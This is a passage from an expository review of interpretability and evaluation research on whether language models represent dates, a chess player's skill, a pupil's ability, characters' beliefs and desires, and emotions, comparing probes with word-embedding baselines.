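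In a more informative test, Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that could be predicted from a person's century. A new probe still found a weak order within centuries, with a correlation of 0.13. Also removing the part shared with the word embeddings reduced the correlation to 0.03, while removing a random part of the same size left it at 0.13. Word associations therefore also contain most of the little detail about dates within a century that the probe could find in Llama-2.

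A typical error of 84 or 95 years is far too large to help determine how well Beethoven could hear in a given year, because his hearing changed completely between 1795 and 1824. However, the probe may underestimate the information in the model. Llama-2 can presumably complete "Beethoven died in" with "1827", so it must be able to produce the exact year in a way that this probe doesn't capture. The probe reads a rough date from one representation, at the last token of a name, and the model may use others when it answers a question.

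### Leaving out whole periods

Barenholtz also divided the figures into five periods with about the same number of people in each, and tested the probe on each period after training it only on the other four. The median errors, in years, were:

| Years of death left out of training | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1151 | 644 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151–1385 | 174 | 191 | 133 |
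| 1386–1599 | 156 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600–1814 | 183 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815–2021 | 398 | 328 | 337 |

With a random selection of people left out instead, the median errors were 174, 139 and 101 years. Leaving out one of the three middle periods therefore did not make the errors much larger. For 1600 to 1814, always guessing the average year of the remaining people would typically be off by more than 250 years, so an error of 97, or even GloVe's 183, is fairly good. If the probe had relied on a separate label for each century, it would have had no basis for dating the people left out.

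This weakens Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence from leaving out one century at a time. Word embeddings can also place people from a missing period between those from the periods before and after it, so this ability doesn't show that a model has learned more than word associations. Vocabulary changes gradually, so people who died around 1700 share some associated words with people who died a century earlier and some with people who died a century later.

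The earliest and latest periods were much harder, because the probe had to extend the timeline beyond the dates it had seen. These errors lowered the overall R² for the five periods to 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia. The static embeddings did worse than guessing the average, with −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the entity embeddings. This is probably the best evidence in Barenholtz's paper that language models learn something static embeddings don't, since the entity embeddings had nearly matched Llama-2 on the ordinary test. But a model with a good general timeline should score much higher than 0.19.

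Newer commercial models have a similar weakness with dated texts. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) took the lists of numbers that such models produce for news articles from May 2020 to October 2025, drew a line from early days to late ones, and ranked other days along it. This worked well for days between their examples but failed for days before or after them. They think the line mainly follows changes in what the news is about. If so, there is no reason to expect the line to continue in the same direction, because the news may change differently between 2023 and 2025 than it did between 2020 and 2022. Similarly, the words that distinguish ancient people from medieval ones do little to distinguish Beethoven's generation from Sagan's.

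### Using word embeddings as a control

Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack models of the world. The language models' extra accuracy might come from a finer set of associations or from something of a different kind, and his comparisons can't fully separate the two. The largest language model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and he recommends repeating the comparison with much larger ones. *The Other Mind* (2025) probed some newer models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but it studied how they judge the similarity of two years, so its results don't show whether they date people more accurately. In those two models, the later layers also reflected how similarly the years were spelled.

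Barenholtz suggests running word embeddings on the same items whenever someone claims to have decoded something from a language model, and then asking what kind of advantage the language model has over them. He recommends testing items whose dates or locations differ from what the associated words suggest. Edward Gibbon would be a good example, because he died in 1794 but wrote about the Roman Empire, so his name often appears near words like "emperor" and "legion". A program that relied on those words would place him much too early.

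Barenholtz applied the same control to claims about feelings. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction in the activations of 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain from similar sentences without it. Barenholtz looked for a similar direction in the averaged word embeddings of each sentence. In one set of sentences, a sentence describing pain scored higher than a painless one 85 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for the language models. Word embeddings were less accurate at separating pain from intense positive experiences, getting 66 to 71 per cent of pairs right, whereas all the language models could separate the two. The language models therefore had an advantage, but a smaller one than the original result might suggest.

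Researchers at Anthropic had found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories that never named the emotion. One described a desperate man who faced arrest, had lost his job and whose wife had left him. Barenholtz didn't have most of these stories, so he used another researcher's set, written to the same instructions. Averaged word embeddings chose the right emotion out of twelve 41 to 51 per cent of the time, while always choosing the commonest would have been right 11 per cent of the time. Leaving out the word "desperate" evidently doesn't remove the words that usually accompany desperation. (Steering with such directions provides separate evidence, which a comparison with word embeddings can't address.)

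A person's abilities and desires should be harder to learn than dates. Beethoven's hearing and wishes changed during his life, but his year of death is fixed and many texts state it outright. Averaging word embeddings ignores word order, so it gives the same result for "Beethoven wanted company and feared solitude" and "Beethoven feared company and wanted solitude". Anyone who understands the two sentences will expect him to accept a dinner invitation in the first case and decline it in the second.

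## What models learn about an agent's ability

Texts seldom state a person's abilities outright, so readers usually have to infer them from what the person does. Chess gives a clean test of whether a model can do this, because a player's strength is measured but doesn't appear in the list of moves. Chess websites give each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. A player rated 200 points above her opponent should score about 76 per cent of the available points in their games, and one rated 500 points above should score about 95 per cent.

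### A chess model that never saw a rating

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The models received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. Nobody gave them the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't repeating memorised games.

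A probe predicted the contents of each square of the board from the model's activations with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent for a network with random parameters. Karvonen then chose a piece that the model was about to move and erased it from the activations, without changing the list of moves. The share of the model's moves that would be legal without that piece rose from about 41 to 92 per cent, so the model uses this internal representation of the board.

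Karvonen next trained a probe to predict the rating of the player with the white pieces from the model's activations at turns 25 to 35. Its predictions were off by 150 points on average. But most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, and even a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215. He therefore set the easier task of classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050. The probe on the trained model got 90.5 per cent right, compared with 69.3 per cent for the one on the untrained network. The model had learned a good deal about skill, though some of the information must be easy to extract from the text of the game, since a probe can recover it even from an untrained network.

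For the steering test, Karvonen subtracted the model's average activations over 2,000 games by weak players from its average over 2,000 games by strong ones. He then added the difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model played against the lowest level of Stockfish, a chess program. The table gives the larger model's win rate in per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

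| Start of the game | No steering | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

Steering the model toward higher skill hardly helped from the standard starting position. Karvonen suggests that the model had little room to improve there, because the players in its training data, with an average rating of 1690, were already better than it was. The effect was much larger after random moves, where steering restored ability that the model already had. The skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of games with random openings as played by weak players, and the model apparently continued to play like them.

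### Strength or the quality of recent moves

The model therefore estimates something like strength and uses it to choose moves. It may only be keeping a running score of how good the moves have been and continuing at the same level. The results from random openings fit this simpler account. A person who learned that the opening was random would stop treating the strange position as evidence about the player. Karvonen's model had no information that the opening was random, so it could have made the same mistake whether it was judging the player or only the moves.

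One way to distinguish the two possibilities is to check which moves become less likely when the skill direction is subtracted. A player rated 1200 will usually recapture when their queen is taken but may miss a combination three moves deep. If the model lost the hard moves and kept the easy ones, it would have something like a representation of what weak players can see. If every good move became less likely by the same amount, the direction would be more like a general measure of move quality. Karvonen reports win rates and the share of legal moves, which don't show which of these happens.

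A simpler control, like Barenholtz's with word embeddings, would use only move frequencies. Strong and weak players choose different openings, so a program that only counted which moves follow which might correctly sort many games by skill without representing a board. Karvonen's only control was the untrained network, and there seems to be no published comparison of his probe with a frequency baseline on the same games.

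The closest experiment is in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025), which divided Lichess games into seven groups by rating and built a table for each group of how likely a move is after the previous four. A new game was assigned to the group whose table made its moves least surprising. After each player had made eight moves, this method was right 31.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing. After fifty moves each, accuracy fell to 26.8 per cent overall, and for the strongest players it fell from 43.3 to 15.3 per cent, hardly better than chance.

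These results suggest that frequencies in the opening, where many games follow the same paths, reveal a fair amount about a player's skill, but that they reveal less later, when most positions are new. That makes counting less likely to match Karvonen's probe, which used the middle of the game. But telling seven neighbouring groups apart is much harder than telling players below 1550 from players above 2050, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

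Another control would estimate players' skill from how far each move falls short of the best one, a method that *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) describes as long established. If this did as well as the probe, that wouldn't count against the probe, since strength at chess is little more than the ability to find good moves. Ability is easier to infer in chess than in most of life because nearly all players want to win. Karvonen's model would treat a father who lets his daughter beat him as a weak player. When Beethoven didn't answer a remark, his companions had to decide whether he couldn't hear it or didn't want to talk, and chess games give a model little training in distinguishing inability from unwillingness.

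### Playing better than the people in the data

A model trained to imitate chess players can play better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess models, also with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

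The models beat their caps only when a setting called *temperature*, which controls how they pick moves, was low. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move with the probability it assigns to that move. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move.

Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of weak players find the best move, and the other 60 per cent divide equally among six different blunders. A model that learns these proportions will play the best move 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. Near 0 it will always play the most common move, which here is the best one, because each blunder has a probability of only 10 per cent. But if all the players who go wrong make the same tempting capture, that blunder becomes the most common move, and the model will play worse than the people it imitates.

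Zhang and colleagues found that the benefit came mostly from a few positions in which the vote avoided a serious error. For the model with the 1000 cap, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. The explanation also requires that the players make different mistakes. In positions common enough to measure, players under the 1500 cap chose less varied moves than those under the lower caps, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why the model with the 1500 cap failed. This is plausible, but they compared only three caps. The two successful models also stopped at about the same level, so the size of the network may partly have limited what they could learn.

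This gives only limited support to Sutskever's claim that a model could work out what someone more able than anyone in its data would do. The models played like people several hundred rating points stronger than the players they learned from, but they didn't need any idea of a stronger player to do so, because the good moves were already the most popular ones. Voting can show how a person would play without her individual lapses, but it can't find a move that all the weak players overlook. Zhang and colleagues write that their result offers no evidence of solutions beyond those of human experts.

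In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the more demanding possibility that a model might combine what different people know. They invented a world of people and places and generated texts by experts who each knew only part of it. When the experts made independent mistakes, the most common answer was usually right. With 100 experts who each had a fifth of the facts right, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly. A model could also do well when experts mostly wrote about what they knew, because it then learned each fact mainly from people who had it right.

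The hard questions required two facts that no single expert knew together, such as the birthplace of a person's employer. A model answered 34 per cent of these correctly, while a shortcut based on which names and relations tend to go together got 20 per cent. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got over 60 per cent. So a model can sometimes combine its sources' knowledge to answer questions that none of them could answer alone, but even this depended on training with 80,000 worked examples of such questions. Combining known facts also falls short of producing an insight that nobody in the data had.

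Estimating unusual ability is difficult too. *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (2024) describes a network trained to estimate players' ratings. In one fast game between players rated 2922 and 3163, the network rated both at about 1460, close to the average player's rating, probably because its training data included so few games between players that strong.

### Asking a model to be a pupil

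When a prompt describes a person's ability, the model only has to act on that description, not infer the ability. Education researchers would like to try out exam questions on language models instead of pupils, so they have measured how well models imitate pupils.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions from a national test in the United States, for which they knew how many pupils had chosen each answer. They placed models and pupils on a common scale with a standard formula:

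P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The average pupil has an ability of 0. A question that half the pupils get right has a difficulty of about 0, so a test-taker with an ability of 2 has an 88 per cent chance of answering it correctly. About 98 per cent of pupils have a lower ability than that. A model that accurately imitated an average pupil would score at the 50th percentile. The table shows the percentiles for four of the models, first when they simply answered the questions and then when the prompt told them to be an average pupil in that grade.

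| | Grade 4 reading, no role | Grade 4 reading, as a pupil | Grade 8 maths, no role | Grade 8 maths, as a pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 99.7 | 61.8 | 70.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2 | 5.2 | 99.3 | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.3 | 67.9 | 43.5 | 49.0 |

The strongest of these models did not follow the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B lowered its performance too far. As a fourth-grader, it did barely better in reading than random guessing, which would score at about the 4th percentile. Mistral-7B matched average eighth-graders in maths fairly well, but it had also done so without the instruction. Srivatsa and colleagues found no combination of model and prompt that worked across all grades and both subjects, and models trained for teaching did no better. Even a score at the 50th percentile would be weak evidence of understanding, because ability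 on this scale depends only on how many questions a test-taker gets right. A model that missed the easy questions and solved the hard ones could still score as average.

Newer models have the same problem. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) tested models on 750 reading questions that 2,359 Norwegian primary-school pupils had answered. They told the models to answer as a typical child of ten or eleven would, and warned that the child might not always be right. Real pupils in the comparison group averaged 68.7 per cent, while GPT-5.4 scored 97.4 per cent in the role and Gemini-3.7-Flash 98.5 per cent. Nearly all the simulated pupils were close to perfect, whereas real classes contain both weak and strong readers. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the real pupils' than any model did.

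Models may also rank simulated pupils in the wrong order. According to *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), when prompts ask for five to seven levels of ability, some simulated weak pupils outscore stronger ones. *StudentSim* (2026) cites work showing that simulated pupils differ from real ones in both the number and the kinds of mistakes they make.

In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models simulated mixed-ability classes of up to 300 pupils. Questions that were hard for the simulated classes tended to be hard for real ones, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.78. However, models that were worse at answering the questions gave better simulations. The simulations may have worked because some of the same questions are difficult for both models and children, rather than because the models know what children can do.

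### Estimating an ability and respecting its limits

Estimating someone's ability from his behaviour is a different task from using that estimate to predict what he will do. Suppose a novel describes a joke whispered at Beethoven's table in 1801. A model might infer from his earlier conduct that he is hard of hearing, and say so if asked, yet have him laugh in the next line because the joke is in the text. The model makes a similar mistake with the simulated pupils when it has a ten-year-old find an answer because the model itself can find it.

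A model can predict a person's mistakes without losing its own knowledge. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that receives the players' ratings with each position and predicts what people of that strength would play. They collected over a million positions in which it predicts a serious blunder for weak players and the best move for stronger ones. Then they trained probes to read 172 facts about the board from the model's activations, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time at every rating, so the activations still encode a threat when Maia-2 predicts that a weak player will overlook it.

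Jiao and colleagues also retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into a move, to choose the best move. In new positions at the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. Most of the gain remained when they trained the layer only on activations for the highest rating and then applied it to the lower ones. Retraining could have taught the layer some chess, but the activations for weak players must already have contained most of what it needed.

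A stated rating can change how a chess model computes a move, even when the move stays the same. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examined positions where a model chose a fork (a move that attacks two pieces at once) at every rating. As the stated rating rose, later layers contributed more to that choice.

Maia-2 does roughly what a good teacher does when she sees both the answer to a problem and how a pupil will get it wrong. Its training suited this unusually well, because each example came with a rating and the training penalised the model whenever it expected a weak player to find a move that he missed. Chatbots' training data probably includes few test papers by ten-year-olds, and their later training rewards correct answers. *StudentSim* calls the resulting problem the *competence paradox*, in which a model's habits of reasoning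 well and being helpful override the description of a less able person.

Srivatsa and colleagues asked models first whether the pupil would get the question right and then, if not, for a likely wrong answer. This should have helped if habit were the only problem. It changed the scores more than their other prompts did, but it didn't always bring them closer to the average pupil's. Balog and Bakken had more success by making models note down a limited number of points from the text and then answer from the notes alone. This brought several models closer to the real pupils. But the researchers had imposed the child's limits, and the models made more mistakes because they had less information.

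A closer counterpart to the chess experiments would give a model twenty of a child's answers, without her age or grade, and ask it to predict her next one. The model would have to estimate her ability and predict an answer at that level, even if it could easily answer the question itself. A model that had learned only how children write might well write convincingly like a child but give the right answer to a question she would get wrong.

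## Whether models keep track of what a person believes and wants

Simulated pupils often get questions right that a real ten-year-old would get wrong, because the model playing them has learned the answer. A model can make the same mistake with a character in a story, by treating the character as if he had information that only the model has. Suppose a story says that Ries moved Beethoven's notebook from the piano to a drawer while Beethoven was out. The model has read that the notebook is in the drawer, but Beethoven doesn't know that. To predict where he will look for it, the model has to use what he believes.

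Psychologists use a *false-belief test*, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, to check whether children can keep track of what someone else believes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which a boy called Maxi thinks his chocolate is in a blue cupboard, but someone moved it to a green one while he was away. The child has to say where Maxi will look. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi thinks the chocolate is still there. A child who says "green" has reported where the chocolate actually is.

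The test works only if there is no easier way to pass it than tracking what Maxi believes. A program could get Maxi's story right by always naming the place where the object was at the start, regardless of what Maxi saw. The same rule would work for thousands of stories with the same plot.

### Kosinski's scores and Ullman's changes

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in a preprint, *Theory of mind may have spontaneously emerged in large language models*, that newer models solved many false-belief tasks (*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, 2026). The psychologist Tomer Ullman responded the same month by testing GPT-3.5 on slightly altered versions of the stories. He found that in many cases the model passed the original story but missed that the change had given the character a different belief (*Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 review).

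One of Ullman's changes made the bag transparent. A character who reads "chocolate" on a bag will expect chocolate, but not if she can see popcorn inside. In others, the character couldn't read the label, or a friend she trusted had already told her what was in the bag. Critics compared the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people watching him.

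Ullman's results show that passing the standard stories was weak evidence, but not that GPT-3.5 had no representation of beliefs. A model could have one and still give the standard answer to a story that resembled the standard ones. Later models did better, but unevenly. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and did better than them at understanding irony. It also describes a 2023 study in which GPT-4 could identify what one character believed about another character's belief, but not always when the researchers reworded the story.

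### Newer models on altered stories

Newer models may have trained on Ullman's stories, which are on the web, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories with the same kinds of changes for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude, and they ran Claude both with and without written reasoning before its answer. Grok-3-mini made the only mistake on the standard false-belief stories, in a story about what one character thought another believed.

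The models also handled most of the altered stories well. On ten questions about five of them, Claude scored 10 with reasoning and 7 without, R1 and Grok-3-mini each scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5. The researchers gave half marks when a model came close or corrected itself when asked to explain. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys.

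Nearly every model failed two further stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back into the room, he can see the flower on the suitcase. Every model answered that he would look on the chest, and Claude, in its reasoning, called the story a "classic false belief task". In the other, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 earned at least half marks.

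De Haan and colleagues think these stories are hard because the reader has to picture the room. They give no human scores for them, and some people would probably say "on the chest" too, since that is where Adu left the flower. But the models may have recognised the plot and answered the question that usually goes with it. De Haan and colleagues doubt this, though they accept that their tests can't fully rule out such shortcuts.

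Stories in which the character's belief is *true* are a useful check. If Maxi watches someone move the chocolate, he will look for it in the green cupboard. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores from an earlier study that used reworded stories about moved objects. The table shows some of these scores, in per cent.

| | Character's belief is false | Character's belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
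| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 |

o1-preview scored very high on false beliefs (middle column), but it often answered wrongly about characters whose beliefs were true, as a model would if it expected every such story to involve a mistake. With more reasoning, o3-mini did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, but o1's score on true beliefs rose from 37 to 49 per cent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, a high score on false beliefs alone is weak evidence that a model tracks what each character has seen.

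### Saying what someone believes and predicting what she will do

Even a model that can say what a character believes may not use that belief to predict her actions. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two-sentence stories about everyday life. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary was likely to be aware of the mould, and whether she would pay for the chips or report the mould. In a third question, they told the models that she had paid and asked whether that was reasonable.

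Language models wrote 3,600 such stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all judged valid. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models they tested.

| | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
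| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-5 nearly always recognised that the character didn't know, yet it got her next action wrong more than a third of the time. Three of these models scored worse than guessing on the third question, which asks whether her action was reasonable. This may be partly because "reasonable" is ambiguous, since buying mouldy food turns out badly even when the buyer has done nothing foolish. That ambiguity doesn't explain the wrong answers about what she will do.

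In another story Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it towards the community garden. GPT-4o answered that the neighbour would keep his distance and alert animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it wrote out a careful argument about the danger and gave the same wrong answer. It had used the snake to predict the behaviour of a man who didn't know there was one. (A story that mentions a hidden snake usually does so because someone is about to meet it, so a model trained on stories may also expect the snake to matter.)

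Gu and colleagues then added the question about awareness and the model's own answer to the prompt before asking what the character would do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 49.5 to 82.8. The models therefore had most of what they needed but often didn't use it. A more sceptical reading is that the reminder supplied the missing step. Once a prompt says that Mary doesn't know about the mould, predicting that she will pay takes little understanding of how beliefs lead to actions.

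Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested ways to close the gap in three smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4 per cent of the awareness questions correctly but only 28.9 per cent of the behaviour questions. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2 per cent, and a little training on a related question and its answer raised it to 69.7 per cent. Showing Llama a similar question and answer in the prompt, without extra training, raised the behaviour score to 66.0 per cent but lowered its score on whether the action was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. A model that had grasped why ignorance matters should have improved on both questions. Saxena and colleagues accept that their results don't settle whether these models lack part of the ability or merely fail to use it. They also found much smaller gaps on some other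 tests, so the size of the gap depends partly on the questions.

The gap can be larger when a model has to act on what others know. *EnactToM* (2026) describes tasks in which a model has to decide whom to inform, when to communicate and how to work through partners who can do only certain things. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3 per cent of the questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7 per cent of the tasks. None of the seven leading models tested succeeded in all three attempts at any hard task. But these tasks also require planning, so a model could fail them even if it tracked its partners' beliefs correctly.

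### Changing the belief and changing the desire

Each story in BigToM, a set that Gandhi and colleagues published in 2023, follows a chain of causes. A character wants something and acts to get it, an event changes the situation, and the character either notices the event or doesn't. Whether she notices it determines what she believes, and her belief and desire together determine what she does next. Many cognitive scientists attribute this causal model of belief and desire to people.

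Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) give an example about Noor, a barista who wants to make a cappuccino with oat milk for a customer who asked for it. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. One can write the prediction of what she will do as a sum over what she might believe:

P(action | what she saw, desire) = Σ_b P(b | what she saw) × P(action | b, desire)

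Here *b* stands for a possible belief. Suppose the probability that Noor pours the milk is 0.95 if she thinks it is oat and 0.10 if she thinks it is almond. If she missed the swap, she is 90 per cent likely to think it is oat, so the chance that she pours is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 87 per cent. If she saw the swap and is 98 per cent likely to think it is almond, the chance falls to about 12 per cent. But if the customer will take any milk, Noor will probably pour it whether or not she saw the swap.

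BigToM showed the gap between belief and action before SimpleToM did. In scores that Zhu and colleagues list, GPT-4 correctly identified a character's belief in both versions of a story 97 per cent of the time, but correctly predicted her action in both only 79 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 53 and 17 per cent. Inferring a belief from an action was harder still, and GPT-4 got both versions right only 40 per cent of the time. More recent models score about 98 per cent on a corrected version of BigToM, so the test no longer distinguishes well between them.

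The two versions of a BigToM story differ in what the character notices, while her desire stays the same. A test of whether a model understands desires would vary the desire instead. Noor would see the swap in both versions, but the customer would insist on oat milk in one and accept any milk in the other. A model that tracks Noor's desire should predict that she will change the milk only when the customer insists on oat. Many published tests vary only the belief, but there seems to be no established test that varies only the desire.

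The closest evidence comes from MMToM-QA, a test with separate questions about the beliefs and goals of a person looking for things at home. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores on a text-only version in which letters replaced the names of objects and places. This removed many helpful associations, such as the one between milk and a fridge. o1-preview scored 96.0 per cent on beliefs but 51.0 on goals, and GPT-4o scored 74.5 and 39.8. No model scored above 60.2 on goals. Goals may be harder for models to infer than beliefs, or the goal questions may simply be harder, since MMToM-QA doesn't match its belief and goal questions as closely as BigToM matches its two versions.

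### Two points of view inside a model

Zhu and colleagues also looked for beliefs inside Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model. They gave it a BigToM story followed by a statement about what was in the pitcher, then trained probes to read from its activations whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
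|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True, and Noor believes it | False, and Noor doesn't believe it |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | True, but Noor doesn't believe it | False, but Noor believes it |

The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the model's *attention heads*, the units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Probes on many heads accurately predicted whether the statement was true. Most probes did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 per cent accurate. Probes on some heads could also distinguish all four cases in the table.

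This is harder to explain by word association than the decoding of dates. Which milk the statement mentions and whether Noor saw the swap are each not enough alone to tell whether she believes the statement. One has to combine them, as with a guest's wish and his seat at the party. A formula that gave each clue a fixed weight could get at most three of the four cases right, or 75 per cent, so the best heads must contain some result of combining the clues. But the combination could be simple. The stories state outright whether the character sees the event, and a model could learn that "does not see" reverses the answer without representing how seeing leads to belief.

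To find out whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues steered the most informative heads by pushing their activations in the direction that the probe associated with a false statement that the character believes. As a control, they pushed the activations in random directions. The table shows the percentage of belief questions that two models answered correctly.

| | Sees the event | Doesn't see it | Both versions right |
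|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering nearly doubled the share of stories in which Mistral answered both questions correctly. Mistral must therefore have already had information about who had seen what, but given it too little weight. Steering raised DeepSeek's score on characters who missed the event but lowered it on characters who saw it, so the share of stories with both answers right barely changed. Steering seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that a character was mistaken, but no better at identifying which characters were.

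Zhu and colleagues then applied the direction they had found using statements about beliefs while Mistral predicted what the character would do. Its accuracy for characters who missed the event rose from 30 to 40 per cent. The representation of belief affects the model's predictions of actions as well as its answers about beliefs. The effect was modest, and the model still got most of these predictions wrong, which is consistent with the gap Gu and colleagues later found in larger models.

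### How a model links a person to what he believes

If a story has several characters, a model also has to keep track of who believes what. Suppose Ries fills a jug with wine and Breuning fills a cup with coffee in another room. To answer what Ries thinks is in the jug, a model needs to retrieve "wine", though "coffee" is just as recent and fits a drinking vessel just as well. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) describes how models do this.

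Roughly, as the model reads the story, it marks each character, object and content with its order of appearance. Ries is the first character, the jug the first object and wine the first content. The model stores the three marks together at the word "wine". When it reaches a question about Ries and the jug, it uses their marks to find the matching content mark. Prakash and colleagues call this step the *binding lookback*. In the *answer lookback*, the model follows the content mark to the word "wine" and retrieves it. The researchers studied this in models from Qwen2.5-14B to Llama-3.1-405B.

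This method is very different from choosing a word that often appears near "Ries" and "jug". It would work equally well if the names were invented and the jug contained gravel. It also helps explain how a general-purpose network could represent a particular man's beliefs without having a separate part for him. But it only keeps records, and a program could keep perfect records of what each person put in each container without representing why a thirsty man would reach for the jug.

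### Emotions and what follows from them

Emotions depend partly on desires. A desperate person, for example, badly wants something and sees no acceptable way to get it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, and recorded the model's activations as it processed them. They calculated a direction for each emotion by subtracting the average activation over all the emotions from the average for that emotion. They used these directions both as probes and for steering.

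Reading emotions from a model's activations is not strong evidence by itself that the model has learned more than word associations, because emotions can also be read to a fair extent from averaged word embeddings. Sofroniew and colleagues expected a simple embedding model to arrange the emotions in much the same way. They therefore tried messages in which almost every word stayed the same. In one, a user says he feels great, has just taken Tylenol and is free of pain, and asks for help getting more. The dose he reports is either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which could kill him.

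In the early layers, the two messages produced no clear difference in the "terrified" direction. In the later layers, the activations lay further along that direction for the larger dose, especially just before the model's reply. A program that added up the emotional associations of each word would score both messages as equally cheerful. To tell them apart, a model has to combine the number with the drug, since 8,000 milligrams of bread would be harmless. The user says he feels great, so the fear isn't his. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation. The test doesn't show whether the model also represents his mistaken belief that the dose is safe.

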